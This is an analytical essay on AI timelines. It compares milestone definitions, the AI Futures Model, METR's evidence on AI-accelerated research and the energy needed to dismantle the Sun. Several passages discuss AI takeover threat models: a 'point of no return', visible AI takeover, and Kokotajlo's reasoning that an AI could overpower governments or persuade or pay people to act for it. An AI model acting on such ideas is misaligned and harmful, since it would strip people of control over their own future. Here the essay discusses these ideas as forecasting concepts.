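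Whether AI is used to eat the Sun may also depend on when it becomes able to. If that happens early because companies or countries are racing, the winners may be more likely to use the Sun quickly. If it happens late, under governments that have been cautious for decades, those governments may be more inclined to leave the Sun alone. A forecaster should therefore estimate the chance that the Sun is used separately for early and late arrival.

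## How other AI milestones are defined

Few forecasters ask about the Sun. Most forecast something closer to present-day AI, and they often use the word "timelines" without saying what the time is until. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), lists six things that people may have in mind:

1. The development of an AI system with particular capabilities.
2. Some effect on the physical world.
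3. The point of no return, when human decisions effectively stop mattering.
4. AI taking over AI research, with people functionally out of the loop.
5. A visible takeover, in which AIs are clearly in charge.
6. The death of every human being.

An AI would count as "strong enough to eat the Sun" once it was capable of dismantling the Sun, whether or not it did so. Most other milestones also concern capabilities, but forecasters measure them in very different ways.

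### Test scores

Along with the forecast about the Sun, Skade forecast when an AI would reach "Elo 4000" on Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests. An Elo rating estimates a contestant's strength from results against other rated contestants. Someone rated *d* points above an opponent should win with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), so someone 400 points ahead should win about 10 times out of 11. By early 2025, only two people had reached 4000.

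This milestone is about as exact as one can be, yet Skade still had to judge whether AI had reached it. In September 2025 an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems at the world finals of the main university programming contest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025). Skade counted this as roughly equivalent to a Codeforces rating of 4000, although a single contest on another platform doesn't produce a Codeforces rating.

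Later results leave little doubt that AI has passed the best human contestants. In July 2026, another OpenAI system solved all five problems in the algorithm division of the AtCoder World Tour Finals and beat every human finalist (The Decoder, *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*, 2026). *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) describes a system that scored 535.4 out of 600 on the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics problems, under the same time and submission limits as the contestants. The best human scored 498.27.

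Skade concluded from the 2025 result that AI was improving faster than expected, and that programming contests require less general intelligence than Skade had thought. The second conclusion makes the milestone less useful, because people chose it as a sign of broader ability. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* said the AtCoder win had not made human programmers obsolete. A contest problem comes with a complete description and an automatic judge, but a working programmer often has to find out what the customer wants.

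### Remote jobs

Milestones about jobs are meant to capture that broader ability. Kokotajlo's November 2023 forecast was for AI that could replace 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote. People do these jobs entirely through a computer, so the AI would not need a body. Fixing the list of jobs in 2023 matters because, if the list were updated every year, AI might take over most remote work and still never reach 99% as people moved into new kinds of remote job.

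In discussing the forecast, Kokotajlo distinguished three meanings of "99% automation". The first is that AI can do 99% of the tasks that people could do remotely in 2023. The second is that it can do 99% of all tasks, which would require sophisticated robots. The third is that it is actually doing 99% of all tasks, which would also require employers to have adopted it. Only the third would appear in employment statistics, and laws, contracts or customers who prefer people could delay it.

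### What an employer would choose

The AI Futures Project has largely stopped using the term "AGI". Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaces it with a series of narrower milestones, and the group has since explained several of them by asking what an employer would prefer.

The first milestone is the Automated Coder. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines it as the point where an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. People could still be better than AI at many parts of the work at that point.

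The 2025 version instead imagines sending the AI back to the company as it was when the group wrote the definition. The AI counts as an Automated Coder if, using 5% of the company's computing power, it would be as productive alone as the human coders would be without AI. This target is fixed, whereas the employer's preference depends on the company at the time. If engineers forget how to work without AI, or AI writes more code than people can maintain, giving up AI becomes harder. The company could then pass the preference test without its AI having improved.

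A company would also consider cost, so it might prefer cheap AI to slightly better engineers. No company has to make this choice, so forecasters would have to ask managers what they would do or estimate the answer from how much AI speeds up the work.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone as roughly the point at which a company would rather fire its human researchers and rely on AI than have a team of the world's best researchers without AI. The 2025 definition concentrates on "research taste", meaning skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. Under that definition, a Superhuman AI Researcher must have as much research taste as the company would have if all its researchers were as skilled as its best one, while using 1% of the company's computing power. It must also qualify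 as an Automated Coder.

Top-Expert-Dominating AI extends the comparison beyond AI companies to virtually all cognitive tasks. Under the AI Futures Project's precise definition, if the AI arrived today with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States. It need not do them all at once, but it must be able to do any 10% of them using half of the country's AI computing power. Like the schema for the Sun threshold, this definition specifies an outcome, resources and a time limit.

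Lifland and colleagues also describe Top-Expert-Dominating AI more simply as AI that can automate all white-collar work. The difference between 95% and all could matter a great deal if the last few jobs are the hardest to automate.

For AI far beyond people, the group needs a scale that continues past the best human. Its Superintelligent AI Researcher is as far above the company's top researcher as two of the gaps between that researcher and the median one. The group converts each level of skill into a number of standard deviations, *s*, above the median:

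> *s*(superintelligent researcher) − *s*(top researcher) = 2 × [*s*(top researcher) − *s*(median researcher)]

If the top researcher is the best of 1,000, or about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, the AI has to be about 9.3 standard deviations above the median. Roughly one researcher in 10²⁰ would reach that level if skill followed a normal distribution. The group suggests imagining an endless supply of researchers drawn from parallel Earths. The definition is exact, but nobody could check it directly. The group defines superintelligence similarly, using the gap between the median professional and the best human at virtually all cognitive tasks.

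### Taking the people away

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposes a test that works for any industry: remove all the people and see what happens to output. Let *B* be what people and machines produce together, *M* what the machines would produce alone, and *H* what the people would produce alone. Her three milestones are then:

| Milestone | What happens if the people leave | Condition |
|---|---|---|
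| Adequacy | Output falls, perhaps catastrophically, but doesn't stop | *M* is above zero |
| Parity | Output falls less than it would if the machines were removed instead | *M* is greater than *H* |
| Supremacy | Output rises | *M* is greater than *B* |

Machines can contribute enormously to an industry without being adequate to run it. In farming, yields would probably fall by well over 90% without modern machinery. But if every farm worker stopped working, the tractors and combine harvesters would sit idle and yields would fall by 100%. The two losses add up to far more than 100% because workers and machines depend on each other.

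Cotra's example of supremacy is chess. A person working with a strong chess program can do no better than accept all its moves, so including them adds the cost of their food without improving the play.

The test needs a time period, which the definitions don't specify. A self-driving tractor would keep ploughing for a few hours after everyone left, but that wouldn't make the farm automated. Cotra has a longer period in mind when she applies the test to AI research. She thinks that if today's AI agents had to continue the research alone, they would probably get stuck and progress would stop within weeks, though she would not be very surprised if they were already adequate.

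The Automated Coder milestone is very close to parity in coding, since both compare AI without people to people without AI. Cotra defines AI research as fully automated when firing the leading company's technical staff would slow its progress by less than 25%. She regards this as somewhat beyond parity, which is true as long as losing the AI would slow the company by more than 25%.

She applies all three tests to both AI research and AI production, which gives six milestones. Production includes chips, chip factories, the machines that equip those factories, and power plants. Research could reach supremacy while production still depended on millions of human workers.

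Adequacy in production is close to another of Cotra's milestones. Planned Obsolescence recounts that in January 2026, in an argument about whether AGI had arrived, the policy writer Dean Ball claimed that the model Claude Opus 4.5 at least met OpenAI's definition. Cotra disagreed, but thought a clearer milestone would be more useful than arguing further about the word. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) proposes a population of AIs that could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without people.

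Cotra considers this a late milestone and suggests weaker versions. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, she asks how many people a given population of AIs would need, and whether those people would need expertise or could follow the AIs' instructions. If 10,000 untrained people could keep all the data centres and chip factories running, the world would be very different from today's, even though AI would not yet be self-sufficient.

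### Energy and political power

Another milestone from the 2023 discussion is energy use 1,000 times today's. The world used about 180,000 terawatt-hours in 2022, an average of roughly 20 terawatts. A thousand times that is 20,000 terawatts, or about an eighth of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Reaching that level takes 10 doublings, compared with 43 for Christiano's Dyson sphere.

Governments and companies already measure energy use, so people would know when the world had reached this milestone. Reaching it would also be a dramatic change, since energy use grew only about tenfold over the past century. But the milestone is based on how much energy the world actually uses rather than on what AI could do.

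Milestones about political power are difficult to define for a different reason. Whether AI could overthrow a government depends on how hard that government fights back, so the forecaster has to specify the government and what AI it has. A weak state with no advanced AI would be a much easier target than a country whose army used AI as good as the attacker's. The Sun threshold avoids this problem by assuming no opposition.

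Kokotajlo treats the ability to overpower people as separate from the ability to do their jobs. He reasons that overpowering people probably requires AI that can do difficult, original research, but not the robots needed for every kind of physical work. An AI might also persuade or pay people to act for it, so it could threaten a government even if it couldn't do physical jobs such as building a house.

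The point of no return is defined by the choices people have left. AI might take those choices away by force, but governments could also give them up by coming to depend on AI that they couldn't safely switch off. Mowshowitz expects people to gradually lose the ability to change course, with no single decisive moment, but still finds it useful to speak of a point. Nobody could easily tell when it had passed, because a failed attempt to change course might only mean that people had tried the wrong thing.

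### How much the wording matters

The best-known evidence that wording affects forecasts comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at one of six leading AI conferences and journals in the previous year. One question was about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another was about "full automation of labor", which exists when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were told in both cases to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider feasibility, not adoption.

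Each respondent gave three combinations of a year and a probability. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves:

| | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | 1,714 | 774 |
| 10% chance by | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50% chance by | 2047 | 2116 |
| 50% chance by, in the 2022 survey | 2060 | 2164 |

The median forecast for full automation of labor was 69 years later than the one for high-level machine intelligence, and the gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. These forecasts seem inconsistent. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation, and full automation of labor should come no later than high-level machine intelligence.

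Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers differ. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job they expected to be among the last to go. Thinking about particular jobs may have made automation seem harder, or brought physical work to mind. Some people may also have predicted adoption rather than feasibility, despite the instructions.

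In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe the survey's full automation of labor as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, but the survey question explicitly excluded deployment as a requirement.

The forecasts also depended on how the survey asked for dates. Half the respondents gave the years by which they thought a milestone had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of being reached. The others gave the probability that it would be reached by certain years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away. For high-level machine intelligence, the median forecast was 17 years away among respondents who named years and 34 years away among those who named probabilities.

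The survey's dates are now out of date, but what it showed about wording still holds. The paper appeared in a journal in October 2025 with answers collected in 2023. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still called it the most recent large expert survey. The Forecasting Research Institute questioned its own panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026, but it used different wording, so its results can't show whether the gap between tasks and occupations has narrowed.

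Cotra guesses that AI will reach adequacy in AI research within a couple of years, parity a couple of years later and supremacy within another year. Her answer to "When will AI automate AI research?" could therefore be about two years or about five, depending on which milestone the questioner means. This fits her claim that changing the definition can double or triple a short forecast.

Better definitions would not resolve all disagreement about timelines. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data still often reach very different conclusions.

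### The milestones side by side

The milestones differ in who could judge them and in whether anyone would notice them arriving:

| Milestone | What it measures | Who could judge it | Does it need physical building? | Could people observe it when it happens? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo 4000 in programming | Contest results | Contest organisers | No | Yes |
| AI able to replace 99% of remote jobs | Range of computer work AI can do | Employers, through trials | No, apart from data centres | Only roughly, as adoption comes later |
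| Automated Coder | AI coders against a company's human coders | The leading AI company | No, apart from data centres | Only if the company tests it or says so |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | AI researchers against the best human team | The leading AI company | No, apart from data centres | Only if the company tests it or says so |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI against top experts at cognitive tasks | Experts in each field | No, apart from data centres | Roughly, as results come in field by field |
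| Adequacy in AI production | Whether output continues without people | Anyone, if the people left | Yes, including robots | Probably not, as the people would stay |
| Supremacy in AI production | Whether people still add to output | Factory owners, by comparing sites | Yes, on a large scale | Yes, if some sites run without people |
| Energy use 1,000 times today's | Power the world uses | Statisticians | Yes, on an enormous scale | Yes |
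| AI able to overthrow a government | Strength against an opponent | Nobody, until it tries | Perhaps very little | Only if it tries |
| Point of no return | Whether human decisions still matter | Possibly nobody | Not necessarily | Probably not |
| Strong enough to eat the Sun | What AI could build with stated time and resources | Engineers, from smaller achievements | Only if the AI must first build up its own resources | No, though anyone could see the finished result |

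The milestones at the two extremes, a contest that lasts a few hours and a thousandfold increase in the world's energy supply, are the easiest to observe. Most of the others depend on a comparison that nobody would normally make, such as running a company without its staff. The Sun threshold has the same weakness, although its clear physical outcome appealed to Taylor.

### From making AI to eating the Sun

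Of these milestones, supremacy in AI production is the closest to the Sun threshold. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra argues that it would bring supremacy at practically any physical goal that one could explain to an alien and that the alien could then judge to have been met, such as mining ore, sending something into space or terraforming a planet. Making AI requires such varied physical and scientific skills that AI which no longer gained anything from human help there would hardly gain from it elsewhere, and people would be "worse than useless".

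The requirement that an alien could judge success excludes goals that depend on human taste, such as cooking a meal that people enjoy. Eating the Sun qualifies, since an astronomer on another planet could watch the Sun lose half its mass.

AI could have supremacy at working close to a star even if its skill at running chip factories were of little use there, because supremacy is a comparison with people, who have no experience of working there either. People would remain useful only if the project needed a skill that they had and that AI had not learned from making chips, robots and power plants and could not quickly pick up. It is hard to think of one, so the argument is fairly convincing within its scope.

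AI could reach supremacy at eating the Sun, meaning that it gains nothing from human engineers, and still be too slow to meet the threshold's time limit. Similarly, the best chess programs no longer benefit from human help, but they still can't win from a hopeless position.

AI could also pass the Sun threshold before reaching supremacy in production. It would pass if it could finish the job in time without people, even if human engineers could have helped it finish sooner. In Cotra's terms, the threshold is adequacy with a deadline, and if the deadline is distant enough, AI might meet it well before supremacy.

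## Estimating when AI will be capable enough

Nobody has a direct way to estimate when AI could invent and plan everything needed to eat the Sun. Forecasters instead estimate when AI will take over AI research and when it will outperform human experts in general, and then judge how much further it would have to go. The most detailed published method is the AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project released in December 2025 and has revised several times since.

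The model first estimates when AI could replace a company's programmers, a milestone called the Automated Coder. It then estimates how long AI would take to match the judgement of the best human researchers, and how fast AI would improve once it did all the research itself.

### Dating the Automated Coder

The model tracks progress in effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with software efficiency. If a new method halves the computing power needed for a given ability, effective compute doubles on the same hardware. The forecaster has to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires. The first version of the model based this estimate on a measure called the time horizon.

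METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, gives models a set of software tasks and compares the results with how long each task takes a skilled person. A model with a 50% time horizon of five hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a person five hours. From 2019 to 2025 the longest time horizon doubled every six months or a little over, and more recently it has doubled about every four months. The AI Futures Project extended this trend until it reached a time horizon that seemed long enough for an Automated Coder.

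But nobody knows what time horizon would be enough. Kokotajlo wondered whether one month at an 80% success rate would do, or whether the horizon would have to be 100 years. Those figures are about ten doublings apart, or more than three years at the recent pace. In April 2026 he lowered his median requirement from three years to one because, according to the AI Futures Project, Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

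Time horizons have also become harder to measure. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls forecasting in January that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later, METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, up from five for its predecessor. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks hard enough to separate the best models.

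In August 2026 the AI Futures Project therefore added two other measures. The forecasters give most weight to coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers at AI companies work because of AI. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the gain from AI is the uplift minus 1. If uplift is now *u* and the gain doubles every *d* months, the time until uplift reaches the level *U* of an Automated Coder is:

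> months = *d* × log₂[(*U* − 1)/(*u* − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. Changing one of them at a time shows how much each matters:

| Estimates | Months from August 2026 | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift is already 4, as Anthropic's staff reported in April | 13 | September 2027 |
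| Uplift is only 1.04, roughly his lower bound | 44 | spring 2030 |
| The gain doubles every 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| An Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

Current uplift matters most here, and the evidence about it is poor. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest it rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but the first figure is a median among heavy users of the company's coding tool and the second is an average from a different survey. METR's experiment found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2. METR (2026) considers that result unreliable because many developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI, and AI may help those developers most.

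The third measure is revenue. The leading AI company's revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. The index has been rising by about 15 points a year. A forecaster guesses how much revenue a company would have when it first built an Automated Coder, then works out when AI will be capable enough to bring in that much.

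All three measures gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same few people chose the inputs for all three. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but admitted they might have leaned towards their existing views. Lifland had also seen the results of the simple uplift model before he settled on his uplift estimates.

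### From coding to superintelligence

An Automated Coder would let a company run its experiments sooner, but people would still have to choose good ones, so the next stage of the model depends on research taste. One important parameter is how much more a top researcher learns from each experiment than a median researcher, which Kokotajlo and Lifland both put at about four times. Another is how quickly AI's taste improves as effective compute grows, which Kokotajlo puts about 30% higher than Lifland does. They based their estimates of this rate partly on how fast AI has moved from poor to excellent human performance at other skills, so they are assuming that research taste will improve similarly.

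The direct evidence on research taste is mixed. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, cites early results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on tasks with checkable answers. But METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). AI may make good research choices when an experiment soon shows which choice was right, but bad ones when success is hard to define. AI research involves both kinds of choice, so a forecasting model that treats taste as one skill could give dates that are too early.

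Once AI does all the research, the speed of takeoff depends on whether recursive self-improvement outpaces the growing difficulty of finding further improvements. The forecasters summarise this in a ratio, *b*, which compares the time each doubling of AI's boost to research takes with the time the previous doubling took. They calculate *b* from improvements in research taste alone.

Suppose the first doubling takes six months. If *b* is 0.7, five doublings take 17 months, and even an endless series would take only 20 months. If *b* is 1.2, five doublings take 45 months, and each one is slower than the last. With Lifland's December 2025 parameters, the median case had a *b* of 1.2, but 38% of the simulations had a *b* below 1. Computing power also keeps growing, so AI can still reach superintelligence when *b* is above 1, though it takes longer.

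In the model, superintelligence has a 43% chance of following the Automated Coder within three years. Lifland used his judgement to raise this to 60%, mainly because the model leaves out any help from AI in designing and making chips or in the wider economy.

### titotal's critique and the later revisions

An earlier model accompanied *AI 2027* in April 2025. Two months later, a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of it, much of it about the shape of the time horizon trend. In many of the model's simulations, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, infinitely many doublings fit into 50 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite by then, whatever its starting value. The first ten doublings take 33 months and the next ten take 11, so requiring a time horizon about 1,000 times longer, which means ten more doublings,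 would delay the forecast by less than a year.

titotal argued that the forecasters had given little justification for this curve, and that the model fitted past data badly when run backwards. titotal also worried that people were making major life decisions on the strength of a model that didn't deserve such trust.

The forecasters justify the curve by arguing that AI will eventually beat people at tasks of every length, at which point its time horizon will be infinite. This is a good reason to expect the trend to bend upwards at some point, but it doesn't support any particular rate or starting date. They also replied that their revised models, with medians of 2029 and 2030, still gave AI about a 25–40% chance of surpassing the best human coders by the end of 2027. They still considered their forecast the best available and challenged others to produce a better one. METR's Thomas Kwa has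 since published a simpler version of the AI Futures Model, with only eight parameters, whose assumptions are easier to examine.

The December 2025 model corrected several faults in the old one. With Lifland's median parameters, the date for a superhuman coder (somewhat stronger than an Automated Coder) moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before then. The old model left out diminishing returns, and an error exaggerated the speed-up from AI partway to a superhuman coder.

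The forecasts have moved earlier since then:

| Update | Automated Coder | Later milestones |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo's median is late 2029 and Lifland's is mid-2032 | |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median is mid-2028, and Lifland's moves by a similar amount | |
| August 2026 | Halstead gives 60% by January 2030 | Kokotajlo gives 50% for a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 |
| November 2026 | | All the forecasters think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and give 35–65% for Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 |

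The April change came mainly from faster growth in time horizons. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared events with the *AI 2027* scenario and found that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The forecasters later raised this figure to 75%. If that pace continued, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. A critic objected that this average relied on test scores and data centre construction, while the forecasters' own estimate of uplift was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted.

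### The November 2026 evidence

The latest change came mostly from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

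Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone was therefore making progress 1.7 times as fast, which is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect this large by November. The December correction had reduced the model's predicted speed-up, which now seemed too small. titotal's objections to the old model were still sound, since a model with bad assumptions can make a more accurate prediction than a better model.

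Doubling the pace of progress requires speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) estimates the required speedup in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Effective compute grows through both software and hardware. If each used to supply half the growth and hardware continues at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall growth rate. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

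Research also needs computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, making software progress two to three times faster takes four to nine times as much labour, because the speedup has to be squared. Ideas also run out sooner at the faster pace, so she arrives at about ten times, close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff report. This estimate depends heavily on the assumption of equal importance. If labour counted for only a third, she would have had to cube the speedup, which gives 8 to 27 times before allowing for ideas running out.

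Lifland and colleagues then dated the Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July to September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI has automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much uplift each index point brings | July or December 2027 |
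| Keep only the AI Futures Model's simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

These methods rely heavily on data from one company, so they could all be wrong for the same reason. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the test results, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other companies. Most of the tests have clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check why METR gives AI so much of the credit.

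Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that six weeks before this evidence appeared, Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Anyone who had believed that estimate had less reason to change their forecast in November.

### Why forecasters still disagree

Other recent forecasts vary from months to decades:

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
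|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence | About a one in three chance within a year if nobody slows down |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Ege Erdil, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize | November 2026 | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, skilled forecasters | April–May 2026 | AI better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical job | Median of 2047, if it happens this century |
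| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | The same | Median of 2050, if it happens this century |

The forecasts differ partly because they define their milestones differently. AI could take over AI research while still being unable to do a few other jobs, which would delay both full automation and the panel's milestone. Christiano's and the AI Futures Project's forecasts also assume no deliberate slowdown, while the panel's does not. These differences could account for some years of the spread, but someone who expects superintelligence in 2027 probably wouldn't expect the automation of office work to take until 2050.

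The forecasters also had different evidence. The panel answered about six months before METR's assessment, and some members might give earlier dates now. But new evidence doesn't explain why Erdil's forecast differs from Christiano's, because both date from the same month.

A more lasting disagreement is about whether automating AI research would make progress keep accelerating. Erdil has argued for years that it would not set off an intelligence explosion, because research depends on experiments and computing power as well as on clever researchers. Tom Davidson, who studies takeoff at the research organisation Forethought, treats this as a separate question from how soon AI will automate research. In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), he thinks the assessment is strong evidence for earlier automation, but only moderate evidence that AI progress would then keep accelerating without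 more computing power. Someone could therefore accept a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and still expect superintelligence to take many more years.

Earlier forecasters avoided both questions by comparing computers with the brain. Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that supercomputers would match people by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Since 1999 Ray Kurzweil has predicted 2029, and since 2001 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, has given even odds by 2028. Cotra's 2020 report estimated how much computing it would take to train a system like the brain, and its median was 2050. Davidson's later model added feedback from automated research and originally gave 2040, but with newer data it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s. Kurzweil's and Legg's dates compare well with most forecasts of their time, but Moravec's first date shows that the method can fail badly.

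The evidence makes a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a serious possibility, but it doesn't justify much confidence in that year because it depends heavily on one company's recent progress and on tasks that are easy to score.

### From expert-level AI to new technology

None of these methods measures whether AI could invent the technology for eating the Sun. Time horizons, uplift and research taste all compare AI with humans on work that humans already do, and no human expert knows how to lift matter out of a star. The AI Futures Model is mainly about research into AI software, and its makers describe its step from there to general ability as very rough. Even its definition of superintelligence specifies only how far AI exceeds the best humans, and the project may need more or less than that.

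An AI that matched the best human experts at everything might therefore still need years to invent the necessary technology. A company could speed up the work by running many copies day and night. But some inventions would probably need physical experiments, such as testing machinery close to the Sun, and extra copies can't make a spacecraft arrive sooner. Christiano's 2023 guess of weeks or months is one of the few published estimates of this gap, and he gave it as a quick answer in conversation.

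A forecaster has to estimate the gap separately and then apply the threshold's time limit. Suppose two people agree that Top-Expert-Dominating AI will arrive in 2028, but one expects the inventing to take a year and the other expects 20. If the threshold allows 100 years, including research, both could give 2028 as the threshold date, as long as the construction also fits within the limit. If it allows only 10 years, the second person has to give a later date, even though the two agree about everything the AI Futures Model predicts.

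## The energy and time needed to dismantle the Sun

Even with all the technology it needed, an AI would still have to lift the Sun's mass out of the Sun's gravity. One commenter on Taylor's essay estimated that dismantling the Sun would take about 20 million years' worth of its energy output, and therefore doubted that 10,000 years would be enough. The estimate is roughly right, but it limits the speed only if sunlight is the sole source of power.

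### How much energy it takes

The energy needed to pull an object completely apart against its own gravity is its gravitational binding energy. For a sphere of uniform density it is

> *U* = 3*GM*²/5*R*

where *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* the mass and *R* the radius. The Sun has a mass of 1.99 × 10³⁰ kilograms and a radius of 6.96 × 10⁸ metres, which gives 2.3 × 10⁴¹ joules. Dividing by the Sun's output of 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts gives 6 × 10¹⁴ seconds, or 19 million years.

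The real Sun is much denser at the centre, so gravity binds it more tightly. *Lunar Laser Ranging Tests of the Equivalence Principle* gives the Sun's binding energy as 3.52 millionths of its mass-energy, which is 6.3 × 10⁴¹ joules, or 52 million years of the Sun's output. The heat already in the Sun's gas equals about half of this and would help the gas expand as the weight above it was removed. The builders would have to supply the other half, about 3.1 × 10⁴¹ joules.

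Taylor's definition requires only half the Sun's mass, and the outer layers are the easiest to remove. According to ESA's *The Sun*, the escape velocity at the surface is 617.6 kilometres per second. The energy needed to lift a kilogram is half the square of that speed, or 1.9 × 10¹¹ joules. Stopping at Mercury's distance instead of leaving the solar system saves only about 1%. For stars smaller than the Sun, radius is roughly proportional to mass, so the energy per kilogram should not change much as the Sun shrinks. Lifting half the Sun therefore takes about 1.9 × 10⁴¹ joules, or 16 million years of the Sun's output.

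Some published figures for the energy per kilogram differ greatly from this one. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (Harry, 2026) lists a value about ten times too low. *Lazarus Stars* (Scoggins and Kipping, 2022) calculates the right value, but also quotes an estimate 100 times higher for a laser method. A very inefficient laser system might use that much energy, but overcoming the Sun's gravity doesn't require it.

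Taylor replied to the commenter that computers need mass-energy as material, not as fuel, but someone still has to lift that material out of the Sun.

### Using fusion instead of sunlight

The Sun contains far more energy than it takes to dismantle it. According to Online Astronomy eText's *The Sun*, the Sun fuses 600 million tonnes of hydrogen per second to produce its light, which works out at 6.4 × 10¹⁴ joules per kilogram. Fusing a kilogram of hydrogen could therefore lift about 3,400 kilograms from the surface if no energy were wasted, or 340 kilograms at 10% efficiency. At perfect efficiency, lifting half the Sun would use about 3 × 10²⁶ kilograms of hydrogen, or 0.03% of the matter lifted.

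Nobody has built a power station that fuses ordinary hydrogen, which reacts extremely slowly even at the centre of the Sun. A less energetic fuel would also work. Harry proposes fusing a mixture of helium and hydrogen in reactors that float inside Jupiter, mainly to replace sunlight on Earth. Each kilogram of the mixture releases 1.3 × 10¹⁴ joules, enough to lift nearly 700 kilograms from the Sun. By Harry's estimate, the giant planets hold enough of the mixture to release 4.9 × 10⁴⁰ joules, about a quarter of the energy needed to lift half the Sun. The builders could take the rest of their fuel from the Sun as they dismantled it.

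Fusion makes a 10,000-year schedule possible in principle, but the power required is immense. Ten thousand years is 3.2 × 10¹¹ seconds, so the average power is the total energy divided by that:

| Task | Energy (joules) | Years of the Sun's output | Average power to finish in 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift half the Sun's mass | 1.9 × 10⁴¹ | 16 million | 1,600 times the Sun's output |
| Disperse a uniform sphere | 2.3 × 10⁴¹ | 19 million | 1,900 times |
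| Disperse the real Sun, with help from its own heat | 3.1 × 10⁴¹ | 26 million | 2,600 times |
| Disperse the real Sun, without that help | 6.3 × 10⁴¹ | 52 million | 5,200 times |

Another commenter suggested building 10¹⁵ fusion reactors, each producing 10¹¹ watts and weighing a million kilograms. Together they would weigh 10²¹ kilograms, which is about 0.3% of Mercury's mass, not a ten-thousandth as the commenter said, and they would produce about a quarter of the Sun's output. Matching the Sun's output would take a little over 1% of Mercury's mass. Producing 1,600 times the Sun's output would take 6 × 10²⁴ kilograms of reactors, about the mass of the Earth.

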